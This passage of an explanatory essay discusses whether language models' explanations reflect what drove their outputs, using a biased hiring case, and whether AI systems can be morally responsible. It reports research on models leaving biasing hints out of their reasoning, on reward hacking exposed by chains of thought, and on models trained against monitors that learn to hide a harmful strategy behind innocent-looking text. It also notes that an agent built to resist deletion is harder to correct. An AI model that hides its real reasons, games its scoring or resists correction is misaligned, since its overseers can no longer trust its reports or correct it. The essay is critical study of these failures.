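These rates depend heavily on the test. Barez and colleagues also cite James Chua and Owain Evans, who found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned their hints in its reasoning 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same training in reasoning. All of these models are now old, so a judge can't use the figures to determine how often a current model leaves out an influence.

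### How a model added 36 and 59

A hint test shows that something is missing from an explanation, but not how the model actually reached its answer. Researchers have to look inside the model to find that out, as a team at Anthropic did with a simple sum.

Most people learn to add 36 and 59 by carrying. Six and nine make 15, so you write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95.

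In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, produces its outputs. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made up of components called features, which often respond to one recognizable thing. They then traced which features led to a given output and altered some of them in the original model to see whether the output changed.

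When a language model added 36 and 59, some of its features responded to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fixes the rough size of the total. Another feature, which works like an entry in a memorized table, responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, so the total must end in 5. Together these give 95 without carrying. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying.

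The table feature is more than a convenient label. It was also active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers that both end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

The model's account of carrying probably came from its training text, where people often explain addition that way. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain themselves in much the same way. The model's explanation was harmless here because the answer was right. But someone who used it to predict the model's mistakes would look for forgotten carries, and might never check whether the model had badly estimated the size of the total.

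In another case from the same research, the model's explanation was misleading as well as incomplete. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps that ended in 4, but the analysis showed that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it needed that value to reach 4. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants did something similar when they adjusted the criteria for police chief to suit the applicant they preferred.

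Sometimes the stated reason was a real cause of the model's answer. The model was given a case of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain. It suggested asking about visual disturbances and explained that the symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

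Reading a model's explanation of its action isn't enough to tell whether it is true. Tracing the action's cause is slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. A judge can't count on anyone tracing the cause of a single disputed hiring decision.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

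Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests make explanations look worse than they are. They say that an explanation in words has to leave things out, so one that omits the hint may only be incomplete.

Researchers first repeated the usual test on three small, openly available models. The hint in some prompts was that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. Other prompts included the answer in their metadata or marked it with black squares. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer did not mention the hint.

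The researchers then checked whether the chains that failed had contributed to the answers anyway. When they replaced each chain with three dots, the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for 60% in one. They also made the models unlearn individual steps. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

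A further analysis found that a hint can affect the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. For example, the hint might change which considerations the model writes down, and these then lead to the hinted answer. This resembles the charitable reading of the hiring case, in which the manager did choose based on education, but only because the better-educated candidate was a man. The stated reason affected the decision, but the woman still doesn't know why she was rejected.

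Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several chains would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, that chance rose to almost 90% for one model with 16 chains. They take increases like this as evidence that the explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful. Drawing more chains hardly raised the chance for the hints in metadata and black squares.

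The 90% figure offers less reassurance to someone who receives only one explanation. Suppose a model mentions an influence in only 10% of its explanations. The chance that none of 16 explanations mentions it is 0.9^16, or about 19%, so there is an 81% chance that at least one does. But a rejected applicant usually gets one explanation, which will leave out the influence nine times out of ten. The result is more useful to an investigator, who can ask 16 times and look for an explanation that differs from the rest.

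Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. For the woman, the label matters less than what the explanation omits. It would mislead her if it left out the man's sex, but not much if it left out how the model added up years of experience.

Researchers disagree about how much a chain of thought usually affects a model's answer. Quanta Magazine cites a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to math questions. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares the steps to mumbling to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would."

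Sometimes a model's chain of thought shows that part of the calculation happened outside the written steps. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change, so anyone following the written steps would get the wrong answer. Readers can find an error like this without access to the model, so it makes sense to read the chain closely before trying more elaborate methods.

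### Using the explanation to predict the next choice

We can check a model's explanation by testing whether it helps us predict what the model will do next, rather than by asking what happened inside the model. Suppose a model says it recommended a candidate because of her education. If education does decide its choices, someone who knows this should be better at guessing whom it will recommend when the candidates' credentials change.

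*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to leave, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, usually with one or two details changed, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions.

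The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The explanations helped for every model, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%, but even for the best models about two-thirds of the predictors' errors remained.

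A plausible explanation might help the predictors even if it came from somebody else. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a very similar test for people, who must describe themselves better than a stranger could. The models passed by a small margin. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other models. In all five families, explanations from other models gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The models' explanations do seem to contain some self-knowledge, but most of their value comes from what any competent model would write about the same answer.

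Some explanations were classed as highly misleading because all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. This happened about 15% of the time for the smallest model and between 5.8% and 8.8% of the time for the commercial models listed.

One of these cases closely resembles the hiring case. GPT-5.2 had to decide what a vehicle should do when staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that staying on course would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. This killed the men again, although the principle it had cited required staying on course. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

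Each model answered each version only once, so this pair alone doesn't show a stable preference. The wider results suggest that hidden bias wasn't the main source of misleading explanations. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing someone's sex, race or age didn't make misleading explanations more common, but changing their education or occupation did. The researchers think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

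The explanations were least useful for moral decisions, so anyone judging such decisions should be cautious about relying on them. The average gain was about 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. An average can also obscure failures in the cases that matter. Suppose a model usually recommends the better-educated candidate, but not when she is a woman competing with a man. The explanation "I go by education" will predict most of the model's choices but get those cases wrong.

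### Giving a model the manager's job

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran an experiment very close to the hiring case in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés from people in information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied only the name on each résumé to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The prompts also told the models not to discriminate.

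With short, simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The models consistently favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The manager's bias was the reverse, but a man who loses an interview because of his sex has the same complaint as the woman.

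The researchers then searched the models' explanations for keywords that would reveal the bias and had another model review the text. They found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which produces a longer chain of thought. In one setting it chose Black and female candidates 10% to 11% more often, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the name, but none of its explanations for those decisions acknowledged the candidate's race or gender.

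Karvonen and Marks suggest that explanations may be more faithful when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. A model can easily choose between résumés without writing out steps, and any résumé contains enough material to justify accepting or rejecting the candidate. If they are right, we should expect a model's stated reasons to be least informative in tasks like hiring.

A company that uses a model can run a similar test on the woman's case. Suppose the company gives the model the two files 100 times with the original names and 100 times with the names swapped. The results below are invented.

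| | Man's file | Woman's file | Model recommends the man | Reason it usually gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | Better education | More experience | 80 times | His education |
| Names swapped | More experience | Better education | 70 times | His experience |

The better-educated candidate won 80 times with a man's name and only 30 times with a woman's. The method we used for the 65 evaluators shows that at most 30 of those 80 recommendations would have gone the same way with the names swapped, so the names were decisive in at least 50. The system's explanation, "his education," left out something that decided most of the outcomes in his favor.

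### What rerunning can and can't settle

We could show that a name had influenced some of the evaluators but couldn't say which ones. Here, all 200 decisions come from one model, so the evidence is about the agent whose explanation we doubt. Unlike a manager, a model that keeps no memory between runs also can't be on guard after a complaint unless the prompt mentions it.

If the company can set the model to choose its most likely next word every time, it can come close to repeating a single decision with only the names changed. That still may not answer the woman's question, because the original decision may have involved chance. If it did, the company can truthfully tell her, at most, how much the names affected her odds.

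A name-swap test needs to be repeated because a model may give different answers to the same file. One different result after a swap is therefore weak evidence that the name affected the decision.

The test also has to reproduce the conditions of the decision. Karvonen and Marks found a racial bias of 6% to 9% when three commercial models answered only yes or no to prompts that included details about Meta. The bias disappeared when the models had to reason step by step first, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. So asking a model for its reasons can change its decision. An auditor who adds "explain your answer" to the prompt may clear a system that was biased when it turned the woman down. The company also needs to have kept the version of the model it used and its exact instructions.

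A model may behave differently when the prompt looks like a test, which is another reason to use real files and real instructions. Mayne and colleagues saw signs that models recognized an evaluation, but only rarely in their experiments.

It is also hard to change only one thing. Names can suggest someone's age, class or religion as well as their sex. Removing them may not help, because other details can carry the same information. When Karvonen and Marks left names off the résumés but added an alumni group, models favored candidates from historically Black colleges over those from comparable colleges with mostly white students. This result doesn't prove that race was the cause, because a college also signals other things, such as prestige.

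Their next experiment gave better evidence. They found patterns of activity inside four open models that differed between descriptions of Black and white people, and between descriptions of men and women. They then shifted this activity to the midpoint between the groups while the models read the résumés. The differences in interview rates usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. The adjustment also greatly reduced the bias linked to colleges, although the researchers had derived it from material that never mentioned those colleges. Investigators cannot run this test on a human manager, because they cannot switch off the manager's awareness of a candidate's sex.

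### How far the comparison with confabulation goes

The model that did the sum, the models given planted hints and the hiring manager all gave fluent reasons that left out what had made the difference. The reasons were the sort that people ordinarily give for such answers. Barez and colleagues suggest a deeper similarity, though they admit this is speculative: brains and language models both do many things in parallel, and a verbal explanation has to turn this into a single sequence of steps.

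The comparison between language models and people who confabulate fails in at least one basic respect. A person who confabulates sincerely believes the explanation, but it is doubtful whether a language model sincerely believes anything. We therefore shouldn't assume that a model's false explanation is an honest mistake, or that it is a lie. The experiments show only that the model's explanation didn't match the actual cause of its action.

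Unlike what the manager tells a colleague in the corridor, a chain of thought comes before the decision and may help to produce it. This makes it a useful record, particularly when it is incriminating. Bowen Baker and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues discuss, found that chains of thought can reveal reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. If an AI agent writes that it will make a failing test pass without fixing the program, and then does so, an investigator has good evidence of what guided it. A chain of thought that contains only respectable reasons is much weaker evidence, as the 63 résumés show.

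Training can weaken this evidence too. Baker's team found that when developers reward a model for chains of thought that pass monitoring, the model learns to write harmless-looking text while continuing the harmful strategy. People also learn which reasons sound acceptable, but nobody adjusts their brains thousands of times until their stated reasons stop causing concern. A judge should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on how its reasoning looks. If so, innocent-looking reasoning is very weak evidence of the model's motives.

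We should also distinguish why a model did something from why it worked. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, gave language models two technical tasks. In one, they chose settings for software that translates programs into machine instructions. Their choices often improved performance while their explanations of the improvement were wrong, and their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. In the other, they adjusted the settings for training a different system. They often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it, and their success rate was 30 points lower than their rate of correct explanation. The explanations seemed equally coherent in both tasks. Two narrow tasks can't show how common this is, but they show that a model's good results aren't evidence for its account of them.

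Barez and colleagues defend holding models to a higher standard than people, who also rationalize. They argue that we can check people's explanations in important matters against documents and other evidence, whereas people often rely on a chain of thought without any such check. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and 21.7% built methods or safety arguments that would fail if the text didn't reflect the model's reasoning. A person who independently classified 100 of the papers agreed with the language model to within one level on a five-level scale 80% of the time, so the figure is only a rough estimate. They add that we have no right to inspect people's thoughts at will, but nothing similar prevents us from looking inside a model.

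The higher standard is also easier to meet. Running two files through a model 200 times is a small job for a company that already uses it to hire people. If the company hasn't done this, it shouldn't give the woman the model's statement about education as the reason she was rejected. It can tell her that the model recommended the man and that nobody has checked why.

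## Deciding whether an AI system can itself be responsible

Suppose the company runs the two files 200 times and finds that the names decided most of the model's recommendations for the man. The woman now has good evidence of discrimination. If the manager had treated her this way, she could ask whether he or she was to blame, but it is less clear that she can ask this about the model.

The model's explanation left out the man's sex, but that doesn't show whether the model is responsible. The hiring manager's explanation is false too, and the manager may still be to blame. A true explanation wouldn't make the model responsible either. A thermostat could accurately display "Heating on because the room is below 18°C," but nobody would resent it for turning the heating on.

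The question matters most for AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act. An agent could choose the man, invite him to an interview and email the woman a rejection without anyone approving each step.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, describe a near consensus that machines can't be moral agents, though the philosophers they quote disagree about why. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that AI systems could be moral agents in principle but that existing ones aren't. Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for what they do. If Tommy destroys Marvin's house, we judge the event differently depending on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human. So the woman may have lost the job unfairly even if the model isn't a wrongdoer.

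### Can it recognize moral reasons and act on them?

On the reasons-responsiveness view, the judge keeps the way of deciding fixed and changes the reasons. The company can do this with a model by editing the files, for example by adding a note that the man had harassed a colleague or by making the woman better on every count.

A current model would probably reject an applicant whose file said he had forged his degree. Fischer and Ravizza require only one such case for reactivity, so the model would pass that part of the test. Receptivity is harder to show, because the agent must recognize reasons in an understandable pattern. Suppose the model rejects the applicant when his file contains the word "forged," but not when it shows that he graduated two years before his university opened. The model seems to be responding to the word rather than to the dishonesty. An investigator should therefore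 present the same reason in several forms, including some unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.

The bias doesn't by itself show that the model is unresponsive to reasons. Karvonen and Marks told their models not to discriminate, and the models discriminated anyway. But the hiring manager also accepts that sex shouldn't count and then lets it count. If this lapse doesn't make the manager unresponsive to reasons in general, it doesn't make the model unresponsive either.

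The main dispute is whether the right pattern of behavior is enough to make an AI system responsible. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) discuss D. L. Gogoshin's argument that a machine that can reliably behave according to moral norms can be responsible and belong to the moral community. Semler thinks that existing systems lack moral understanding and don't respond to moral reasons in the required way. On this account, they don't even act intentionally, because they have no mental states.

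Semler takes a functionalist approach, in which moral agency depends on what something can do, not what it is made of. One of Semler's thought experiments asks us to imagine TJ, an alien who speaks English and gets along with humans, and to decide whether TJ's standing as a moral agent should change if TJ's brain turned out to be made of gummy worms. A functionalist objection to current AI systems leaves room for better ones to overcome it.

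Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own. The model's dispositions come from developers who chose how to train it and can still change them. This makes the model seem more like Judith, in whom scientists implanted a desire to be violent, than like someone with an ordinary upbringing. Parents also shape their children on purpose, but children grow up to question what they were taught, whereas developers can retrain a model that departs from what they wanted.

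People write "I take full responsibility" so often that a model trained on their text could easily produce the sentence whether or not it regarded itself as responsible.

### Does its conduct show regard for anyone?

On the quality-of-will view, the model is to blame only if its recommendation showed too little regard for the woman. We can look for two of Arpaly's three signs of moral concern in a model. One is whether it points out, without prompting, that a rejection letter would hurt its reader. Another is how forceful an instruction it takes to get a cruel letter from it. The third is what the model feels, if it feels anything, and we have no comparable way to find that out.

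Sparrow and Flenady think that responsibility makes sense only for something that could conceivably feel remorse and be a fit object of punishment. They think we must also be able to imagine feeling remorse for blaming it unjustly. We tell remorse apart from irritation by people's faces and voices, and they ask what it would mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They admit that tying responsibility to the body is controversial, and it does seem too strict, since a letter from a stranger can convince us that the stranger is sorry. But we already know that the stranger is a person and that people can feel remorse. We don't know whether a model can, and it could learn to write a moving apology from the human apologies in its training text.

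If the model has no attitude toward the woman, her resentment has the wrong target. She might resent "whoever read my file" and then learn that nobody did. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* gives attitudes like resentment an important role in how people harmed by AI systems can make sense of what happened to them. Developers take Strawson's objective attitude toward a model almost literally, because they manage, adjust and train it.

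We may be able to decide whether to use a model without knowing whether it cares about anyone. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) assumes that language models aren't moral agents and sets aside the question of their responsibility. He proposes ten functional criteria, which concern how a system behaves. The table applies them to the hiring model.

| Brophy's criterion | What it could mean for the hiring model |
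|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Its choices are ones that fair people could defend |
| Context sensitivity | It makes allowance for a career break due to illness |
| Normative integrity | It sticks to fairness despite biases in its training text |
| Metaethical awareness | It acknowledges reasonable disagreement, for example about hiring quotas |
| Systemic resilience | Hidden instructions in a résumé don't sway it |
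| Trustworthiness | Its record on the other criteria justifies relying on it |
| Corrigibility | Correcting it reliably changes its later choices |
| Partial transparency | It gives useful, if incomplete, insight into how it chose |
| Functional autonomy | It can handle applications without constant supervision |
| Moral imagination | It can question an unfair requirement in the job description |

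Brophy expects some readers to call this moral fakery, like an actor playing a virtuous character. He accepts the comparison as long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. That reliability may be enough for a company choosing software. But a model could meet all ten criteria and have no regard for anyone, so meeting them wouldn't make it responsible on the quality-of-will view.

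Brophy uses Huckleberry Finn as an example of moral imagination. A model trained on text from before the American Civil War might condemn Huck for helping Jim, and Brophy would like a system that could reject the norms in its training text. Arpaly's Huck protects Jim out of regard for him but can't explain why this is right. Brophy's system would be almost the opposite, because it could explain perfectly why helping Jim is right, but its explanation would be weak evidence that it cared about him.

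### Can it answer for what it did?

Anyone can ask an AI model to justify its recommendation and get a sensible reply, and Brophy thinks this is enough for some purposes. He calls an explanation a "sound confabulation" if it gives a coherent, well-reasoned ethical justification for an output without necessarily reflecting what caused it. He considers such explanations legitimate because they help people interpret and correct the system, and because people also often find reasons for their moral judgments afterwards.

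The hiring case shows the weakness of this standard. "His education" is a sound confabulation, since it would justify choosing the man, but it is also the answer that misled the woman. Brophy's tests for normative integrity might still reveal the bias, because they involve auditing the training data and checking the outputs, but the explanation itself would not help to reveal it.

Sparrow and Flenady take from the philosopher Robert Brandom the idea that asserting something makes you responsible for defending it and for accepting what follows from it. Someone who claims that an object is wholly copper should accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is wholly aluminum, and act accordingly. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't understand what the words mean, and so isn't about to grab a favorite toy and run.

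Sparrow and Flenady conclude that if machines can't be responsible, they can't assert anything or give testimony. They compare a model's output to the sounds of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" when it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a measuring instrument, but the parrot hasn't made a claim. Somebody has to vouch for a machine before its output can justify a belief, and that person can't justify the belief just by saying that the machine said so.

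We can test whether the hiring model's answers commit it to anything. If it gives education as its reason on Monday, it should choose the better-educated woman on Tuesday or give a good reason for not doing so. Without memory between runs, the model's Monday answer can't affect its Tuesday choice, but the company could save the answer and add it to the model's instructions. If the model then acted on it consistently, it would be treating its stated reason as a commitment, which the two-year-old doesn't do.

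Sparrow and Flenady note that ChatGPT can sometimes report that a red thing isn't green, but can't stop at a red light. That gap is closing, because driverless cars do stop at red lights. Sparrow and Flenady add that ChatGPT also can't be responsible for failing to stop. This point is harder to answer, but it assumes that machines can't be responsible, which is what we are trying to decide. We can learn from their argument what else we must accept if that is true, but it gives no separate reason to believe it.

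The model's explanations still have some use. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, a model's explanations helped other models predict its choices, so a company can treat them like readings from an instrument of known accuracy.

### Which parts of responsibility could apply?

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, draws on current accounts of responsibility to show how we might hold AI systems responsible. He concedes in his notes that this will differ from the robust responsibility we ascribe to people. He also notes that we fine corporations even though they could not plausibly respond to punishment as a person would. According to Vallor and Vierkant, he has argued elsewhere that responsibility takes many forms, and that we can demand that an AI system do better in the future.

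An AI system may be responsible in some of Shoemaker's three senses but not others. A bias could be attributable to the model, at least in a thin sense, because "this model favors men" describes a stable tendency that predicts its choices. Answerability fits less well. Tigard would like systems to give people better explanations of why things happen to them, but accepts that machines can't answer for themselves as moral agents.

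A company can restrict, retrain or withdraw a model that has treated someone unfairly, so accountability might seem to fit better. But even when these sanctions work, they may not amount to blame, just as a mechanic who replaces a car's faulty brakes makes the car safer without blaming it. Tigard also warns that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

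### Vallor and Vierkant's argument from vulnerability

Vallor and Vierkant also deny that today's machines can be responsible, but think that philosophers have often looked for the problem in the wrong place. Many have worried that nobody knows enough about what an AI system will do, or controls it enough, to be responsible for the result.

1. People often don't know why they acted as they did, and have less control over their behavior than they suppose.
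2. We are still justified in holding people responsible, because doing so helps them to become better agents.
3. So gaps in knowledge and control can't be what separates machines from people.
4. Holding people responsible improves them because they are vulnerable to it. Other people's resentment can hurt them, and they can feel shame or lose their place among people who trusted them.
5. Machines aren't vulnerable in this way, so these practices can't do for a machine what they do for a person.

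The second step comes from philosophers such as Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think of responsible agency as a skill. Vallor and Vierkant compare it to mountain biking, which takes constant practice, and contrast it with lactose intolerance, which you just have. Other people's reactions are part of the practice. On this account, the woman's anger could make the manager a fairer judge of candidates, even if the manager never learns what went wrong last time.

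They illustrate the argument with a doctor who misses a diagnosis and honestly can't say why, leaving a patient permanently disabled. The doctor still has to answer to the patient, and the patient's distress may make the doctor check more guesses with a colleague. If an AI system makes the same mistake, and the only medical professional involved is part of a large team and checks samples of the system's results, it isn't clear who must answer. But if a single medic invented and built the system and is the only person to deploy it, that medic clearly has to answer for the failure, even if they have no idea why it happened.

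These cases support the claim that a person can be answerable despite being ignorant. They do less to explain why a machine isn't answerable, because the system is equally invulnerable whether its inventor or a team uses it, and nobody thinks of demanding an answer from it in either case. The difference is in the position of the people, which Vallor and Vierkant consider the bigger problem.

The third step also needs more support. Most drivers have imperfect eyesight, but eyesight still matters to whether someone should drive. Perhaps people know and control enough of what they do to be responsible, while machines know nothing at all. Vallor and Vierkant's conclusion is more secure than this step, though. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that machines don't seem to qualify as moral agents even if we grant them the relevant knowledge and control, so something else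 must be missing.

Vulnerability alone isn't enough for responsibility, since a dog can suffer when people are angry with it and isn't morally responsible for biting. Vallor and Vierkant don't claim otherwise. They describe an airline desk agent who faces a stranded passenger after an automated system cancels the flight. The agent is vulnerable to the passenger's anger but neither caused the problem nor has the power to solve it, so the anger is unfair and the agent learns nothing from it.

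It is harder to say whether vulnerability is necessary. Imagine a rich, retired manager who knowingly rejected women for years, feels no shame about it and doesn't care what anyone thinks. Blaming him probably won't improve him, but most people would still think he deserves it, and they could point out that he understood what he was doing. Vallor and Vierkant include moral understanding among the minimum requirements for responsible agency, and it seems to explain this case better than vulnerability does.

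Vulnerability does explain what the woman loses when she complains to a model. If the manager turns red and can't meet her eye, she knows her complaint has had some effect. A model can reply politely to a thousand complaints without losing anything. Vallor and Vierkant think that exchanges between people who can hurt each other build trust and shape how we understand ourselves, so losing them would matter even if machines behaved well. Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap* describes a doctoral project they supervise, due to run until 2028, on how this kind of gap may estrange people from the human origins of technological harm.

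### The case for holding the system responsible

Gogoshin accepts, like Vallor and Vierkant, that responsibility is justified by the improvements it brings, but thinks we can separate those improvements from emotions such as resentment. On this view, if engineers can get a machine to behave well by other means, they have cultivated a responsible machine. Vallor and Vierkant reply that the aim is to develop moral agents, not just better behavior. They cite a comparison with an asteroid, which we can steer away from Earth without making it responsible.

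The comparison isn't entirely apt for language models. Unlike an asteroid's path, a model's output depends on the content of a complaint. If the woman writes that the recommendation ignored her ten years of experience, the model may revise it. A defender of Gogoshin could add that a person who improves after criticism has also changed because of outside influence.

Vallor and Vierkant need to show that the model doesn't understand the complaint, and they mostly assert it. One relevant test would be whether the correction extends to other cases. A manager who takes the woman's complaint seriously will look again at other women's files. If the model reconsiders only her file, it has responded to the complaint without learning much from it. If the correction reliably changed how it treated other people, in situations the complaint didn't mention, the comparison with the asteroid would be much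 less convincing.

Another defense compares AI systems to organizations. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, the philosopher Christian List suggests that it might be appropriate to hold AI systems themselves responsible, as it is with group agents such as organizations. We blame companies even though they have no faces or feelings of their own. If lacking these doesn't excuse an oil company for a spill, it seems arbitrary to excuse an AI system for the same reason.

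The comparison with corporations answers the objection that only an individual with feelings can be responsible. But a company contains people who can understand a complaint, feel ashamed of what they did together and persuade their colleagues to change. It also has money to pay compensation and records of its promises. The hiring model has none of these unless somebody provides them. Vallor and Vierkant draw a less comforting lesson from the comparison, because corporations are also much less vulnerable than the people they affect.

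The law could require each AI agent to hold funds, as a company does, and use them to compensate people it had treated unfairly. The woman would get her money, and the agent would have less to spend on its other tasks. This would secure repair, which is one part of accountability. Sparrow and Flenady link punishment to suffering, so on their account it wouldn't be punishment. The arrangement might work more like an insurance fund than a responsible agent.

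### If every explanation were true

A model's unreliable explanations aren't enough to show that it can't be responsible. If they were, the hiring manager couldn't be responsible either. To see what unfaithful explanations add to the case against machines, we can imagine a model that always correctly identifies what produced its output and tells the woman, "I recommended him because he is a man."

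| Objection to holding the model responsible | Would it remain? |
|---|---|
| We can't learn from the model why it chose the man | No |
| Its answers don't commit it to anything later | Yes, unless it remembers them and acts on them |
| It doesn't understand moral reasons | Yes, because it could name a cause without seeing why the cause is objectionable |
| It isn't conscious | Yes |
| It has no lasting identity | Yes |
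| It has nothing to lose | Yes |

Even a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't show whether the model was conscious. If the model were asked why it apologized, it might correctly reply that the woman's complaint and its training made an apology likely, but we still wouldn't know whether it felt anything.

Philosophers disagree about how much consciousness matters to moral responsibility. Semler argues that phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent, isn't necessary for moral agency. Semler accepts, though, that artificial agents without consciousness could not play certain roles in the moral community, even if they were responsible. Levy's requirement instead concerns whether information is available across the whole mind. Arpaly's quality-of-will view allows that people can care about something without noticing, but the people in her examples can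 all feel.

Whether an AI system has a lasting identity depends more on its design. A company can run many copies of one model at once, and replace them all before the woman's complaint arrives. She would then have to decide whether to blame the copy that read her file, every copy of that version, or the new version that has taken over its work. A person who turned her down ten years ago is still the same person, and may remember it. Developers could build a single agent that kept its own records and stayed in the same job for years. She would then have one agent to complain to, and it would be easier to hold that agent to its answers.

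An agent with something to lose is harder to design. Deleting the agent would end its work, but it isn't clear that this would be a loss for the agent unless it mattered to the agent that it continued to exist. An instruction to avoid deletion would make the agent behave as though this mattered to it. Developers should hesitate to add such an instruction to make blame more effective, because an agent that resists deletion is harder to correct.

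## Deciding who must answer for what an AI system did

If the hiring model can't be responsible for turning the woman down, she needs to know who is. The developer, the company and the employee who approved the model's recommendation all contributed, but each has an excuse. The developer never wrote a rule that favored men. The company instructed the model not to discriminate. The employee had read that the recommendation was based on the man's education.

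### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible in cases like this. In outline, his argument is:

1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behavior well enough.
2. The makers and users of a machine that learns can't always do this, because its behavior changes as it learns.
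3. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no one seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for it.

The second step is weaker for the hiring model than for a machine that keeps learning on the job. A company usually runs a fixed version of a model, which it can't fully predict but can test. Karvonen and Marks found bias in such models just by changing the names on résumés, so the company can't say that nobody could have known about it. The first step is also doubtful, since Vallor and Vierkant's doctor has to answer for a missed diagnosis without being able to explain it.

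Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but there is no human we can blame. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can't be a reason to do the impossible, so there must be someone we can blame.

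This won't comfort the woman, who can say without contradiction that she lost the job because of her sex and that nobody is to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call that an accident, but they think people often stop looking for someone to blame too early because they forget that blame can be indirect. If you sabotage a car, you may be to blame for the crash even though somebody else was driving. Similarly, an engineer who ignored a test that revealed the model's bias may be to blame for a rejection in an office they have never visited.

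They also object to the idea that somebody must be to blame because we would have blamed a human manager for the same decision. If the model isn't a moral agent, a young child may be a better comparison than a manager. I think this also supports their point about indirect blame, because when a child does damage we usually ask what the adults were doing.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks many people are likely to be responsible for any harm that an AI system causes, so the real problem is the opposite of a responsibility gap. By "responsible" he means answerable. On his account, you are answerable for a harm if you caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if you were not at fault.

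His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver still owes the child's family an answer, even if all he can say is that he did his best and couldn't have prevented it. It would be callous of him to say the accident had nothing to do with him.

Kiener calls this *strict* moral answerability. It is broader than Smith's version, on which people answer only for what reflects their judgment. He supports it with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason doesn't disappear when you fail to do what it favors. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today and didn't, you now have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. The driver can't undo the accident, so he should do the next best thing, which includes explaining himself to the family. Kiener claims only that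 this best explains what the driver owes, not that it is a conclusive proof.

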